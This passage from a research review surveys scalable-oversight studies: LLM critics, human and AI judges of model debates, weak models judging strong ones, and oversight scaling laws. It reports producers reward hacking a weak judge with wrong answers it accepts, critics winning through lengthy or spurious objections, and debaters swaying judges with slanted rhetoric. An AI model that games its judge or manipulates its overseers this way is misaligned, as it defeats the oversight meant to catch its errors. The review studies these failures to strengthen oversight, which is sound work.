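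Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) did the same for computer code. Its critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, and also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT's training data that raters had called flawless. But the critics also reported some bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. So people mostly helped by rejecting false alarms, and they depended on the critic to find the bugs.

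A critic may not need to be as capable as the producer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) tested eight models as both producers and critics, and a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged who was right. The old GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of its critiques. The 95% figure measures agreement with another AI model, and a critic can score well by objecting only to obvious mistakes while missing the more worrying ones.

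Critics also helped when a weak judge selected programs in Arcadia Alignment's experiment. When the judge saw a critique of each program, its favourite from a larger batch was no longer worse than its favourite from a smaller one. Using the most damaging of several critiques made no clear difference, so an ordinary critique seems to have been enough at this level of selection.

### People judging debates between models

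Debate gives the judge two advocates instead of one critic. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed that two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a weaker judge decides which is right. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent would benefit from exposing it.

In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, made judges still more accurate by training the debaters to win. Debate helped less when judges could read the story too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from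 debaters quoting useful passages, rather than from judges getting better at checking arguments.

Later experiments put the two sides on a more equal footing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. The 507 human judgements came from non-experts, who chose between two statements before and after reading:

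| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after. That improvement is unlikely to be luck, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than tossing a coin, and the 9-point lead over the people who had a single adviser could also be chance. The people who saw a debate started with more wrong beliefs, which left them more room to improve. The vote among several judges looks more promising.

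The people who most need correcting may benefit least from AI debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Accuracy improved by 15.2% among those with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% among sceptics, who started with more wrong answers.

How good debate looks also depends on what it is compared with. In most of these experiments, the single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several kinds of help against a strong model that argued for whichever answer it believed, and none gave people an overall advantage. The researchers knew of no published test in which help for human judges had beaten that baseline with a modern model.

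This is a serious objection to using debate routinely to get answers. It matters less for oversight, because an adviser that says what it believes is a good guide only if it is honest and usually right, and people want oversight for cases where they can't assume that.

Debaters can win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side used slanted rhetoric without changing the evidence, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only slanted debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so typical slanted rhetoric probably has a smaller effect. But rewarding a model for winning debates selects for rhetoric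 that sways the judge in much the same way.

### Weaker models judging stronger ones

Experiments with AI judges can vary the gap in ability between judge and producer more precisely. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. The stronger model in each pair wrote an answer, a copy of the same model acted as critic, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, compared with when the judge heard only the producer defend its answer. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers.

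| Task | Producer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B) | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Programming (gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B) | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Programming (Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles (Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5) | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| Puzzles (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash) | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |

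The benefit did not shrink as the gap grew. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it gained as much as any programming judge. We can't conclude much from this, because both large gaps were on puzzles and all the small ones were on programming. The first gain also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The share of wrong answers that these judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges became less careful when they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky's team reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 82% of those made without a critic, but in only 31% of those made with one. With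 a critic, it often just summarised what each side had said. Human judges with an AI assistant could easily fall into the same habit.

A single critique gave almost all the benefit and rebuttals made no measurable difference, so this kind of help takes fairly little effort. But Elasky and his co-authors measured only how well the judges labelled answers, and did not train the producer to win the judge's approval.

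In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its final answer correct. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the producer's accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there. A producer rewarded using the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result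 and the peak without a critic.

The later decline matters more than the two-point difference between the peaks, because on a question with no known answer, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The producer learned to exploit this judge sooner, and a single critique protected the judge less. Letting the producer answer the critic restored accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with one critique. In Elasky's experiment these replies made no difference, perhaps because the producer hadn't trained against those judges.

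### Whether help keeps pace with the ability to mislead

A developer can use the producer itself as the critic, so the critic should get better at finding mistakes as the producer gets better at hiding them. Kenton's team give this as their reason for expecting debate to keep working as models improve, while other defences may not.

The judge doesn't improve in the same way, though, and it still has to decide which side to believe. Kenton's team trained a critic using the correct answers and found that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct answer, it improved only slowly. A critic's ability to identify correct solutions can evidently exceed its ability to persuade a judge of them. People might be easier or harder to convince than a small model.

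Critics can exploit judges too. In early trials, Kenton's critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was wrong. The team fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but acknowledge that the limit also stops critics from explaining subtle errors properly. They think models will exploit the judge unless developers impose restrictions like this. They also describe a similar experiment by another group, in which the producer became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

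In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed as the gap in ability between overseer and model grows. They rated ability on an Elo scale and fitted curves to the results of four games between weaker overseers and stronger models. At a gap of 400 points, a chess player would expect to score about 9% against the stronger opponent. For that gap, even with a chain of intermediate models to help bridge it, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

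This is consistent with Elasky's results, because help can raise a judge's success rate by as much as before even as the overall rate falls. But whether to trust a verdict depends on the overall rate, and a judge who improves from 30% to 45% is still wrong more often than right.

### Questions without known answers

In all these experiments, somebody knew the answer, even though the work was beyond the judge's ability. Kenton's team say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks that nobody can check. Elasky's team say their results give a reason to try such tasks but no evidence about them.

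People who expect the benefits to carry over think a critic can turn a vague judgement into smaller claims that are easier to check. Someone reading a research proposal may not know whether it will work, but can probably understand an objection that the two groups in the experiment will differ in age as well as in treatment. Many flaws in fuzzy work are like this, so critics should help judges find them.

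Other flaws can't be confirmed by looking up or testing a single claim. If a critic says that a plan rests on a mistaken view of what matters, the producer can give a persuasive reply, and the judge may have to decide by which side sounds better. Liu's experiment suggests that style would then have some influence on the decision. Kenton and colleagues also expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to spot outside mathematics.

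If the answer key is wrong, an experiment will count a judge's correct verdict as a mistake. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the automatically generated answers in many collections of test questions were often wrong. Its researchers abandoned several of these collections, including APPS, the source of Wen's programming problems.

Researchers could get closer to the hard cases by using questions whose answers are not yet known, such as whether a published finding will hold up when another laboratory repeats the experiment. They could train two models to win judges' approval on such questions, one with a critic present and one without, and then wait for the answers. This would be slow and would still cover only questions that an experiment can eventually settle, but nobody could train on the answers or leak them to the judge.
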